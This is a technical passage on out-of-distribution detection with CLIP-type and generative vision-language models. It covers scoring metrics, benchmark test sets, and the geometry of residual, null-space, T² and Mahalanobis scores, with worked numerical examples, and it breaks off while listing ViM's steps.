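# Out-of-distribution detection in vision-language models with residual and null-space methods

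## The detection problem and the geometry it needs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether each input to a machine-learning model resembles a stated reference, such as the model's training images or a list of classes the user cares about. Inputs that resemble the reference are in-distribution (ID), and the rest are OOD. An ordinary image classifier needs this check because it cannot abstain and assigns one of its classes to every input. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a model that confidently labels a picture of a crab "clapping", although its training set contains nothing related to crabs.

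One family of detectors works on the embedding, the vector that represents an input at some layer of a model. These detectors split the vector into a part that familiar data (or the model's own weights) account for and a remainder, which they measure. The method is easy to apply to vision-language models (VLMs), which handle images and text together, because they also turn images into vectors. How well it works on VLMs is less clear, especially for novel inputs whose vectors leave little or no remainder.

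### A score and a threshold

A detector gives each input an OOD score and flags the input as OOD if the score is above a threshold. Nobody has a representative sample of OOD inputs, so researchers usually set the threshold using ID data alone, at the value that lets 95% of it through. Some papers flip the sign so that a high score means ID, and multiplying by −1 converts between the two conventions.

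The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. For example, if five ID images score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five OOD images score 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, the OOD image scores higher in 23 of the 25 ID–OOD pairs. In the other two, the ID image at 7 scores higher than the OOD images at 5 and 6. The AUROC is 92%, while random scores would give about 50%.

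FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five ID images, accepting 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to sit just above 7. Two of the five OOD images are then accepted, and FPR95 is 40%. If the ID image that scores 7 scored 4.5 instead, AUROC would rise by eight points to 100%, while FPR95 would drop from 40% to zero. FPR95 depends heavily on the few worst-scoring ID inputs, so two detectors with similar AUROCs can have very different FPR95s.

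A second problem is that papers define FPR95 differently. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as above. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, treats OOD inputs as the positives, so a false positive is an ID image that the detector flags. Under this definition, the detector in the example needs a threshold low enough to catch all five OOD images. That threshold also flags one ID image in five, so FPR95 is 20% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

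### Kinds of shift, and the usual test sets

Semantic shift means new kinds of content, while covariate shift means familiar content that looks different because of another camera, noise or ink marks. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as ID because it is still a dog, but Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) found in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that earlier work either left such images out of the test or counted them as OOD. They proposed four groups (training ID, covariate-shifted ID, near-OOD and far-OOD) and asked detectors to accept the first two and flag the last two. This is hard for any test that only measures where a vector lies, because a distance does not show why the vector moved.

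Near-OOD inputs are hard to tell from ID inputs, usually because they are similar, while far-OOD inputs are easy to tell apart, usually because they are very different. The exact definitions vary. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), used "near" for semantic shift alone and "far" for semantic shift plus an obvious change of domain. Version 1.5 still groups test sets by content for small image collections, but for the thousand classes of ImageNet it groups them by how badly existing detectors did on them. Lower scores on the near-OOD sets for ImageNet are therefore partly a result of how the sets were grouped. Li and colleagues list iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD, while OpenOOD v1.5 lists both as far-OOD, so the name of the test set is a safer guide than the label.

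Most experiments take ImageNet-1K as ID: about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Seven OOD sets recur.

| OOD test set | Content | Images |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 classes of plants | 10,000 |
| SUN | 50 kinds of scene | 10,000 |
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 10,000 |
| Textures | 47 surface patterns | 5,640 |
| OpenImage-O | varied photographs, selected one by one | 17,632 |
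| NINCO | 64 classes, every image checked for ImageNet objects | 5,879 |
| SSB-hard | 980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21K | 49,000 |

The first four come from *MOS* (2021), which selected categories absent from ImageNet-1K, and later work such as *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reuses them. Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O from Flickr photographs without a list of tags, to get a natural spread of content. Many images in the older sets show objects from ID classes, so *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduced NINCO, whose OOD images may not show an object of any ID class, even in the background.

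### CLIP-type models and maximum concept matching

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to texts. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts. Each encoder produces a vector, a linear map carries that vector into a shared space, and the model divides the result by its length. All embeddings therefore have length one and differ only in direction. The dot product of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, called their cosine similarity. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

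The team trained the model on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, gathered with 500,000 search queries to cover as many visual concepts as possible. In each batch of N = 32,768 pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. The trained model can classify images without further training. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and assigns an image to the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the image's embedding.

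Maximum concept matching (MCM) turns this classifier into a detector, and it is the baseline against which nearly all later CLIP methods compare themselves. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, take the cosine similarities s₁, …, s_K between an image x and the K class sentences and compute

$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}}(x)=\max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

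where the temperature τ is 1 in their experiments. A high value means ID here. With three classes, an image with similarities 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 scores 0.356, and one with 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20 scores 0.337, barely above the one third that a perfectly undecided image would get. The scores sit close together, but only their order matters for detection.

The softmax is used because the largest similarity alone overlaps a good deal between ID and OOD images. Ming and colleagues observed that an OOD image tends to be about equally similar to all the class sentences, whereas an ID image is much more similar to one. The softmax captures this difference by comparing the largest similarity with the others. Assuming that OOD images behave this way, they proved that above a certain temperature the softmax score accepts no more OOD inputs than the raw maximum does. Many later methods add sentences for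 the unknown, such as "an unrelated object", to the denominator. In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) found detectors of this kind resilient to image noise but very sensitive to how the sentences are worded.

### What "in-distribution" means for a pre-trained model

For a classifier trained from scratch, the training set is the natural reference for what counts as in-distribution (ID). That reference would be useless for CLIP, whose 400 million web training images include a little of almost everything. Ming and colleagues therefore define ID by the user's class list and explicitly exclude the pre-training data from the definition. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, a survey by Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), adopts the same definition. Changing the list changes the detection problem and its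 difficulty without any retraining. In Ming and colleagues' tests against iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, the same CLIP model had an average FPR95 of 0.33% with a list of ten ImageNet classes and 32.58% with a hundred.

An image can thus be OOD for the task but familiar to the model. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this case. They took networks pre-trained on ImageNet-1K, trained only a final linear layer on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and tested on held-out ImageNet images from other classes. They scored each image by the classifier's largest softmax probability. A ResNet-50 pre-trained with labels reached an AUROC of 95.8%, while the same architecture pre-trained without labels, using MoCo v2, reached 69.4%. On iSUN, a set of low-resolution images unlike the pre-training data, the two scored almost the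 same, at 88.5% and 87.2%. The researchers explain the results by arguing that training with labels packs each pre-training class into a tight cluster, while training without them scatters these images, so that some land inside the region of an ID class. They also found CLIP vulnerable to familiar OOD images.

Li and colleagues worry that CLIP has already learned the categories in the usual OOD test sets, so a detector's good scores there may not carry over to categories CLIP hasn't learned. They suggest testing on pathology slides or satellite images instead.

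A residual test has to estimate how ID embeddings vary, so the user must supply a modest number of reference images, not just a list of class names. ID then means "like these images", which is close to "in one of these classes" but narrower, because the images also share cameras, backgrounds and styles. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) makes a version of this objection to all feature-based detectors, arguing that they mistake a large distance in feature space for being OOD. The objection seems right as a matter of definition. How much it matters in practice depends on how often feature distance and OOD status disagree, which is an empirical question.

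### Generative models and where to read them

Generative VLMs write text about images. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G et al., 2026) describes their common design in three parts. A vision encoder, often CLIP's own, turns the image into a sequence of vectors, one for each patch. A connector maps these vectors to "vision tokens" in the input space of a language model. The language model processes the vision tokens together with the tokens of the user's question, layer by layer, and produces the answer. Developers typically start from a pre-trained encoder and train a new connector for each language model (*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, 2026).

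There is no single embedding of the image in such a model, and a detector can read vectors at several places. Kogilathota and colleagues use three:

- the average of the vision encoder's patch vectors, before the connector;
- the language model's internal state at the last vision token, at a chosen layer;
- its state at the last token of the question, just before the answer begins.

The first two depend on the image alone. In most current models, the vision tokens come before the question and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the states at vision tokens contain nothing about the question, as *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out. The state at the last question token combines information from the image and the question. A detector there may respond to an odd question about an ordinary photograph, which may or may not be what the user wants.

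Where the vector is read can greatly affect results, at least on a related task. Kogilathota and colleagues trained small networks on each kind of vector to predict whether the model was about to describe something not in the image. Averaged over eight models, the AUROC was 0.69 for the encoder, 0.69 for the last vision token and 0.87 for the last question token, with both tokens read at the final layer. In one model, FastVLM-7B, the last question token gave the worst result of the three. Predicting such errors is not OOD detection, but these differences suggest that a result from one layer or model may not hold for another.

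Some newer designs send visual features to the language model by more than one route. Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen team, merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one vision token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also adds features from three levels of the vision encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model. Vectors at the connector's main output therefore lack some of the visual information that the language model receives.

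### Subspaces in two dimensions

Suppose the ID embeddings form a long, thin cloud of points in the plane, centred on the origin, with a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix are the variances, 4 and 0.01. The other entries measure whether the two coordinates rise and fall together, and here they are zero. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the eigenvectors of this matrix, which are the perpendicular directions in which the cloud varies most, second most and so on. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. Here the first principal component is the horizontal axis. If we keep only that component, the principal space is the horizontal line. High-variance directions like this one are called dominant directions.

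Projecting a point onto the line means dropping a perpendicular to it, so the point (1, 1) lands on (1, 0). The residual is the difference, (0, 1). It lies in the orthogonal complement of the principal space, which is the set of all vectors perpendicular to that space. A residual of length 1 is ten vertical standard deviations, so (1, 1) is very unusual for this cloud. The point (10, 0) is also unusual, at five standard deviations along the horizontal, but its residual is zero, so any test that uses only the residual will miss it.

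Other distances do register it. The in-subspace distance, T², sums the squared coordinates inside the principal space, each divided by the variance in its direction, which gives 10²/4 = 25 for (10, 0). The squared Mahalanobis distance is the same sum over all directions. For (1, 1) it is 1/4 + 1/0.01 = 100.25, nearly all of it from the low-variance direction.

With N dimensions instead of two, let z be an embedding, μ the ID mean, and Q the matrix whose columns are the first D principal components. The residual and its score are

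$$r=(I-QQ^{\top})(z-\mu),\qquad \text{score}=\lVert r\rVert .$$

By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared length of z − μ equals the squared length of its projection plus the squared length of r. The user chooses D, which determines how much of the space counts as familiar.

### Null space and residual space

Wang and colleagues distinguish the null space from the residual space, though papers often treat them as one idea. The last layer of a classifier computes its class scores, or logits, as $l = W^{\top}x + b$ from a feature vector x. The null space consists of the directions that $W^{\top}$ maps to zero, so moving x along one of them changes no logit. The weights alone determine this space. The residual space is the orthogonal complement of the principal space and is determined by the ID data.

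In the flat cloud above, suppose the classifier has a single logit, the sum of the two coordinates. Its null direction is the diagonal (1, −1), while the residual direction is vertical. Moving from the origin to (1, −1) leaves the logit unchanged and produces a residual of length 1. Moving from the origin to (0, 1) also produces a residual of length 1, but raises the logit by 1. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes the residual score as using information that the logits lose. That description is exactly true of the null space but only partly true of the residual space.

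ViM's residual score depends mainly on the data, but the weights also affect it slightly through the choice of origin. Wang and colleagues measure residuals from the point $-(W^{\top})^{+}b$, where the bias term disappears (the plus sign denotes a pseudoinverse), rather than from the ID mean. They then take eigenvectors of the data matrix $X^{\top}X$ around that point. If the ID mean lies far from this origin, the leading eigenvector will point largely towards the mean.

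The two spaces also differ in size. With N features and C classes, the null space has at least N − C dimensions. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A base-size vision transformer has only 768 features, so 1,000 class vectors can span the whole feature space, leaving only the zero vector in the null space. A residual space exists whenever D is smaller than N.

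In a CLIP-type model, the embeddings of the class sentences replace W. The subspace they span is the text span, and the part of an image embedding perpendicular to it adds nothing to the dot product with any class sentence. The perpendicular part still affects the dot products indirectly, because the embedding has length one and a longer perpendicular part means a shorter part within the text span. Ten class names span at most ten of the 512 dimensions in the CLIP model that Ming and colleagues mainly used, while a thousand names could span all of them.

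## What a projection test can and cannot register

Some limits of these detectors follow from algebra alone. A projection discards certain directions, so an input that differs from a familiar one only along those directions gets the same score. Scores that use only the logits miss differences in the null space, and residual scores miss differences in the principal space.

### Shifts that leave every class score unchanged

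Adding a null-space vector v to a classifier's feature vector x leaves the logits l as they were:

$$W^{\top}(x+v)+b = W^{\top}x + 0 + b = l.$$

Adding a null-space vector of any length to a feature vector leaves the logits unchanged, so the predicted class, the softmax probabilities and every OOD score that uses only the logits stay the same too. Any difference between two feature vectors splits into a part in the null space and a part perpendicular to it, and only the perpendicular part affects the logits.

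*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues) applies this identity to the free energy, a widely used OOD score equal to $-\log\sum_k e^{l_k}$. A large logit for any class makes the energy low, and detectors flag inputs with high energy. If the feature vectors of an OOD input and an ID input differ by a null-space vector, the two inputs have the same energy. Some other shifts barely change the energy. A shift of length s perpendicular to the null space changes the logit vector by at least σs, where σ is the smallest non-zero singular value of W, and by exactly σs in the worst direction. With σ = 0.01, a feature vector can move ten units and change the logit vector by only 0.1.

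The researchers propose two remedies. One puts an extra linear layer before the classifier's last layer to reduce the number of feature dimensions. The other adds a training penalty that grows as σ shrinks. They tested both on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 128 features, trained with VOS, which generates artificial outliers in feature space. The results below are averages over five OOD test sets and five training runs. The null-space sizes assume that the ten class vectors are linearly independent.

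| Features | Penalty on small σ | Null-space dimensions | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | no | 118 | 33.66% | 92.15% |
| 128 | yes | 118 | 33.19% | 92.92% |
| 96 | yes | 86 | 28.22% | 94.78% |
| 64 | yes | 54 | 28.93% | 94.57% |
| 32 | yes | 22 | 28.29% | 94.25% |
| 10 | no | 0 | 37.61% | 92.71% |

The best setting cut FPR95 by 5.4 percentage points, though the standard deviation across runs was 2.2 points for the baseline and 4.2 for the improved model. Removing the null space entirely raised FPR95 above the baseline and lowered classification accuracy from about 95% to 92%. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suggest that ten dimensions are too few for a method that has to model ID data and generate outliers in the same space.

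On CIFAR-100, the best settings lowered FPR95 from 71.0% to 68.6% for VOS and from 71.9% to 66.1% for FFS, a related method. The largest gain came with Dream-OOD, which trains on synthetic outlier images. Cutting that network's 512 features to 100, which leaves no null space, lowered FPR95 from 50.96% to 42.77%. But the penalty alone reached 44.33% with all 512 features and a null space of at least 412 dimensions, so most of the gain did not require shrinking the null space.

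The identity is certain, but these results are weak evidence that null-space differences cause many missed detections in practice. Algebra gives another reason for doubt, because two linear layers with nothing nonlinear between them amount to a single linear map, so the ten logits still depend on at most ten combinations of the original 128 features. The extra layer can change what the network learns in training, but it can't pass on everything the old last layer discarded.

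Other detectors use the discarded part directly. NuSA measures how much of a feature vector lies in the null space, and ViM turns the length of the residual into an extra logit.

### Shifts that leave the residual unchanged

With P for the matrix of the first D principal components (Q in the earlier formula, a letter that engineers use for the squared length of the residual), the residual is

$$r(x) = (I-PP^{\top})(x-\mu).$$

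Any vector v in the principal space equals Pa for some a, and $P^{\top}P = I$, so

$$r(x+v) = r(x) + Pa - P(P^{\top}P)a = r(x).$$

Moving an input by a vector v within the principal space leaves its residual unchanged, however long v is. The proof assumes nothing about how the data are distributed. If v has any component outside the principal space, the residual vector changes.

The usual score is only the length of the residual, so it discards the residual's direction. Suppose two directions lie outside the principal space and an in-distribution (ID) image has the residual (0.1, 0). A novel image with the residual (0, 0.1) gets the same score, even if ID images never vary in the second direction.

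Power engineers met the same identity as a security problem. A control centre estimates the state of a grid, such as the voltage angles s, from meter readings z, using a linear model z = Hs + e with measurement errors e. It then computes the residual z − Hŝ, where ŝ is the estimate, and suspects bad readings if the residual is too long. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can add Hc to the readings, for any vector c. The estimate moves to ŝ + c, and the new residual is

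$$z + Hc - H(\hat{s}+c) = z - H\hat{s}.$$

An error in the column space of H, however large, passes the test whenever the original readings would have passed. In simulations of a test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to plant a chosen value for one state variable usually had to compromise only ten meters. The attacker must know H. No one designs ordinary novel images to evade the test, so whether their novelty falls inside the principal space depends on how the encoder represents them.

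### Unit-length embeddings

CLIP embeddings have length one, and some tests project them without subtracting a mean. The Pythagorean theorem then gives

$$\lVert r(x)\rVert^2 = 1 - \lVert P^{\top}x\rVert^2.$$

The last term is the captured energy, the share of the squared length that lies in the principal space. A longer residual means lower captured energy, so the two scores rank all inputs identically. NeCo is the captured-energy version of this test for vectors of any length. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* describes it as the relative feature norm inside the principal subspace.

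Normalising also removes the residual's invariance to content inside the principal space. Suppose that before normalisation an embedding has a component of length a inside the principal space and one of length b outside it. After normalisation, the squared residual is b²/(a² + b²). With a = 3 and b = 1 this is 0.10. If extra content inside the principal space raises a to 7, the squared residual falls to 0.02, although the part outside hasn't changed. So a picture with a strange object among very typical surroundings could score as more familiar than the object alone. Content that partly cancels the component inside the principal space raises the squared residual, to 0.50 if a falls to 1. These examples change the vectors directly, but an encoder is nonlinear, so adding an object to a picture need not add a fixed vector to its embedding.

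The equation fails if the test subtracts the ID mean. The squared length of x − μ is 1 + ‖μ‖² − 2μᵀx, which varies between images, so the captured energy no longer determines the residual.

### What distance inside the principal space adds

The in-subspace distance, T², recovers some of what the residual leaves out. Write $t_i$ for the coordinate of x − μ along the i-th eigenvector of the ID covariance matrix and $\lambda_i$ for the variance in that direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over all N eigenvectors, as SAS's *Relationship of Principal Components to Multivariate Control Charts* derives from the usual matrix formula. It splits after the first D terms:

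$$M^2 = \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}}_{T^2} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=D+1}^{N}\frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}}_{\text{weighted residual}}.$$

The ordinary squared residual has the same terms as the second sum, without the division by variance.

Moving an input from the mean by a distance δ along a direction with variance λ adds δ²/λ to the squared Mahalanobis distance, M². If the input starts at a distance t from the mean along that direction, with t negative on one side, the increase is (2tδ + δ²)/λ. This still averages δ²/λ over ID inputs, because t averages zero. Raising M² by 9 from the mean takes a shift of 30 along a direction with a standard deviation of 10, but only 0.3 along one with a standard deviation of 0.1. Mahalanobis distance therefore registers movement along dominant directions, but the movement has to be large compared with the spread of the ID data.

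Suppose the ID embeddings have three coordinates, centred on zero, with standard deviations 10, 3 and 0.1. The principal space consists of the first two axes. If the data are normally distributed, 95% of ID inputs have a residual shorter than 0.20 and 95% have a T² below 5.99.

| Input | Residual length | T² | M² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 1) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 100.69 | fails the residual test |
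| (60, 0, 0.05) | 0.05 | 36.00 | 36.25 | fails the T² test |
| (8, −4, 0.05) | 0.05 | 2.42 | 2.67 | passes both |

The input (5, 2, 1) has typical coordinates within the principal space but lies ten standard deviations outside it. The input (60, 0, 0.05) is six standard deviations out along the first axis. A residual test would accept it, and would give it the same score if its first coordinate were 6,000. The input (8, −4, 0.05) is close to the overall mean by every measure in the table.

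The input (8, −4, 0.05) could still be OOD if the ID cloud has gaps. Suppose the cloud consists of four equally common classes centred at (±14, 0, 0) and (0, ±4.2, 0), each with standard deviations 1.4, 0.42 and 0.1. The whole cloud has almost exactly the standard deviations 10, 3 and 0.1. The input passes the T² test even with a threshold recalculated for this cloud, about 2.7, but it lies in empty space between the classes. Its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class is about 33, while 95% of that class's members score below 7.8. Either a class-wise distance or the distance to the nearest reference images would flag it. If the cloud is instead a single ellipsoid with no gaps, the input is in an ordinary location for ID data, and those distances wouldn't flag it either.

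### The same pair of tests in factories

Process engineers have used this pair of tests for decades. Jackson and Mudholkar (1979) developed quality-control tests for the residuals of a principal component model, covering both single observations and groups. MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, explain why a plant should chart the squared residual (Q) alongside T².

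In one example, two quality measurements have a correlation of −0.94. A customer complains about a lot that looks normal on each measurement's own chart, but a plot of the two measurements together shows it well outside the usual narrow ellipse. If both measurements have a variance of 1, the variances along the two principal axes are 1.94 and 0.06. A lot that is one standard deviation high on one measurement and one low on the other follows the usual pattern, and its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2/1.94, or about 1. A lot that is one standard deviation high on both breaks the pattern, and its squared distance is 2/0.06, or about 33.

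When there are many measurements, MacGregor and Kourti would apply T² only to the leading components. They argue that the last components mostly represent noise, and that dividing by their tiny variances would set off alarms over deviations of no practical importance. But T² on the leading components detects only unusually large movements of a kind already in the reference data. A new type of event moves the observation off the plane those components span, and Q detects that movement without dividing by tiny variances.

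Recent papers still use the T² and Q charts together. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) calls them complementary. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) uses T² for variation within known operating bounds and Q for events that break the correlations between variables. Dunia and Qin's *Subspace Approach to Multidimensional Fault Identification and Reconstruction* describes each fault by its own subspace and studies which faults are detectable. In those terms, a fault whose subspace lies inside the principal space never affects Q.

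Running two tests raises the number of false alarms. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) counts a sample as fault-free only if T² and the squared residual are both below their 99% limits. For normally distributed data the two statistics are independent, so about 98% of fault-free samples pass both tests. With two 95% limits, only about 90% would pass, and passing 95% overall requires setting each limit at about 97.5%.

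Jackson and Mudholkar assume the covariance matrix is known, which they consider reasonable for many quality-control applications. This assumption suits embeddings poorly, because the user has to estimate hundreds of variances from reference images. With n images, at most n − 1 of the estimated variances are above zero, so 300 images in a 512-dimensional space leave at least 213 directions with no estimated variance. The full Mahalanobis distance is then undefined without some correction, and even new ID images will usually have a residual in those directions.

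### How large to make the principal space

If D is small, ordinary variation among ID inputs ends up in the residual and hides the novelty, but if D is large, the principal space includes directions in which novelty might have appeared.

The three-dimensional example shows both problems. With D = 1, the residual also includes the second axis. ID residuals have a typical length of about 3, and the 95% threshold rises from 0.20 to about 5.9. The input (5, 2, 1), which clearly failed with D = 2, has a residual of 2.2 and passes. With D = 3, every input has a residual of zero.

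A common way to choose D is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, as *A Systematic Analysis* does. In the example, the first axis alone explains 91.7% of the variance, so a 90% threshold gives D = 1, which misses (5, 2, 1), while a 99% threshold gives D = 2, which catches it. MacGregor and Kourti consider cross-validation perhaps the most reliable way to choose D. Both methods measure only how well the components describe the ID data, so the D they give may not be the best one for detecting OOD inputs.

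How much a larger D weakens detection depends on the direction of the novelty. If that direction were uniformly random, an average share of 1 − D/N of the novelty's squared length would fall in the residual. With 100 components out of 768, that is 87%, which would leave plenty to detect because the residual might contain little ID variance. If novelty tends to follow the dominant directions, the share could be far lower for the same D.

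### Counting dimensions for class names

For a CLIP-type model, the span of the K class-text embeddings (the text span) can replace the principal space. If these embeddings are the rows of a matrix with d columns, the text span has as many dimensions as the rank of the matrix, and its complement has d minus the rank.

If K is below d, the complement has at least d − K dimensions. If K is d or more, a nonzero complement exists only if the sentence embeddings have rank below d. Otherwise they span the whole space, and every image, ID or OOD, has a residual of zero.

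However, rank is sensitive to small differences between embeddings. Two almost identical sentences can count as two dimensions, even though the second adds only a small component in a new direction. A thousand class texts could therefore have full rank while nearly all their variation lies in far fewer dimensions. A user can keep only the main directions of the text matrix, but must then choose how many, which brings back the problem of choosing D.

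Wording templates can also change the number of text vectors. Methods commonly average the embeddings of several sentences per class ("a photo of a dog", "a drawing of a dog"), which still gives one vector per class. If the test keeps each sentence's embedding separate, ten classes with sixty templates each give 600 vectors, enough in principle to span 512 dimensions.

The complement affects maximum concept matching (MCM) only through normalisation, and the effect is small. The earlier image has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to three class sentences, and its MCM score is 0.356. Adding a vector of length 0.75, perpendicular to the image embedding and to all three sentence embeddings, increases the image embedding's length from 1 to 1.25. Normalisation then multiplies every similarity by 0.8, giving 0.24, 0.16 and 0.16. The order of the classes stays the same, and the MCM score falls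 only to 0.351. The same addition would change a text-span residual much more.

The softmax in MCM also discards one direction within the span of the class texts, because adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the softmax unchanged. Before normalisation, the score therefore depends only on the differences between class texts, which span at most K − 1 dimensions.

### Inputs that no score on the embedding can separate

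If the encoder gives an OOD image the same embedding as an ID image, any score computed from the embedding alone is the same for both, including the residual, T², class-wise distance and neighbour distance. If OOD and ID images have the same distribution of embeddings, every such score has an AUROC of 50%.

A residual test does almost as badly when an OOD image and an ID image have nearly identical embeddings as when the embeddings are identical. A projection never lengthens a vector, so the residual lengths of two embeddings differ by at most the distance between them. If an OOD image's embedding lies within 0.01 of an ID image's, their residual lengths differ by at most 0.01 for any choice of D.

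Testing an earlier layer may still help. Two images with identical vectors at one layer can have different vectors at an earlier layer, if the layers between have merged them. Later layers can't separate them again when each layer depends only on the one before. The difference at the earlier layer may not be easy to find, however.

Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, prove a result about another kind of OOD input, which is hard to reject because it matches the ID class texts about as well as ID images do. They consider a model used in a series of environments, each with its own images and class list. In each environment, images from the others count as OOD. The score is the image's largest cosine similarity to the current class texts, which is MCM without the softmax, and a high score indicates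 ID.

Let m be the mean score of ID images. Sekeh and Wisell call another environment η-hard if the mean score of its images is at least m − η. For every threshold ℓ below m − η, they prove that

$$\text{share of OOD accepted} \ge \frac{m-\eta-\ell}{1-\ell}, \qquad \text{share of ID accepted} \ge \frac{m-\ell}{1-\ell}.$$

A cosine can't exceed 1, so if a share p of images scores ℓ or more, the mean score is at most p + (1 − p)ℓ. Solving for p gives both bounds. The two guaranteed shares differ by η/(1 − ℓ), which is small when η is small.

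Sekeh and Wisell conclude from this that no threshold that retains the ID data can reliably reject a hard environment. That goes further than the theorem, which compares minimum acceptance rates and covers only thresholds below m − η. Suppose every ID image scores 0.30 and every OOD image scores 0.285. With η = 0.02, the OOD environment is hard by definition, yet a threshold of 0.29 separates the two groups perfectly. The theorem doesn't apply to that threshold because it lies above m − η = 0.28. Detection depends on the gap between the means relative to the spread of the scores, but the definition of hardness uses only the gap.

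The bounds are also loose at the similarities in these examples. With m = 0.30, η = 0.02 and ℓ = 0.20, the theorem guarantees that the detector accepts at least 12.5% of ID images and at least 10% of OOD images. The true rates could both be near 100%, or they could be far apart. The paper also gives an upper bound on AUROC for cases where OOD images score higher on average than ID images. If the difference in means is 0.02 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.03, AUROC can be at most 82%, so the detector could still be fairly good.

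The theorem holds for score distributions of any shape. Other results in the paper rely on assumptions about how similarities change between environments, how closely OOD inputs match the classes, and how large the training gradients are. Sekeh and Wisell do not verify these assumptions, and they leave experiments to later work.

They also prove that environments with similar image embeddings are hard to tell apart, but the result is of little use for CLIP before fine-tuning. If ID images have an average cosine of 0.3 with their own class text, and paired images from the two environments have an average cosine of 0.8, the lower bound on the mean OOD score is −0.65, which any plausible set of scores satisfies. The bound becomes informative only once training has brought images much closer to their class texts.

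The result on growing class lists is more definite. If a detector keeps the class texts from every environment it has encountered, each new text can raise an image's largest similarity but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, the share of OOD images it accepts can therefore only stay the same or rise. The same holds for a text-span residual, because projecting onto a larger subspace never lengthens the residual. In either case, a user who extends the class list needs to reset the threshold. With a residual test, the user also needs to check that the complement still has dimensions left.

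## Benchmark tests of null-space and residual scores on image classifiers

### The first null-space scores

In *Kernel Null Space Methods for Novelty Detection* (2013), Bodesheim, Freytag and colleagues found directions along which the training images within each known class do not vary, so each class maps to a single point. They scored a new image by its distance to the nearest of these points. Their null space comes from the training data, not from a classifier's weights. The method beat every other detector they tried on Caltech-256 and ImageNet.

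Null Space Analysis (NuSA) uses the weights. For a network layer with input x, Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, compute

$$\mathrm{NuSA}(x)=\frac{\lVert P_W x\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert},$$

where P_W projects onto the span of the layer's weight vectors. The ratio is 1 for an input with no null-space part and 0 for one that lies entirely in the null space. A low ratio marks an outlier.

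In one demonstration, noise from a network's null space was added to a photograph. The result looks badly corrupted to a person, but the network's output is the same as for the original, however strong the noise. This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which a change too small to see alters the prediction.

During training, Cook and colleagues also summed the ratio over every fully connected layer, multiplied the sum by a constant λ, and added the result to the classification loss. Because training minimises the loss, the extra term lowers the ratio and pushes training images towards the null space, but the test flags images with a low ratio. A term that helped the test would need the opposite sign, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

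In these small experiments, a network with 32 hidden units learned to classify two to nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the remaining classes served as outliers. The extra term barely affected classification accuracy. With five known classes, averaged over all 252 ways of choosing them, NuSA outperformed several standard outlier detectors but did worse than three that use distances or angles to training points. The input features came from a larger network trained on all ten classes, so the "unknown" classes were not new to the network that produced the features.

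### How ViM combines the residual with the logits

The Residual score is the length of the residual. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) had already used a reconstruction error close to it. Wang and colleagues noted that logits lose whatever lies in the null space, while the Residual score ignores which class an image resembles. Their ViM score (2022) combines logits and the Residual score in five steps.

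1. Move the origin of the feature space to the point where the bias term disappears, so that the logits are $l=W^{\top}x$.
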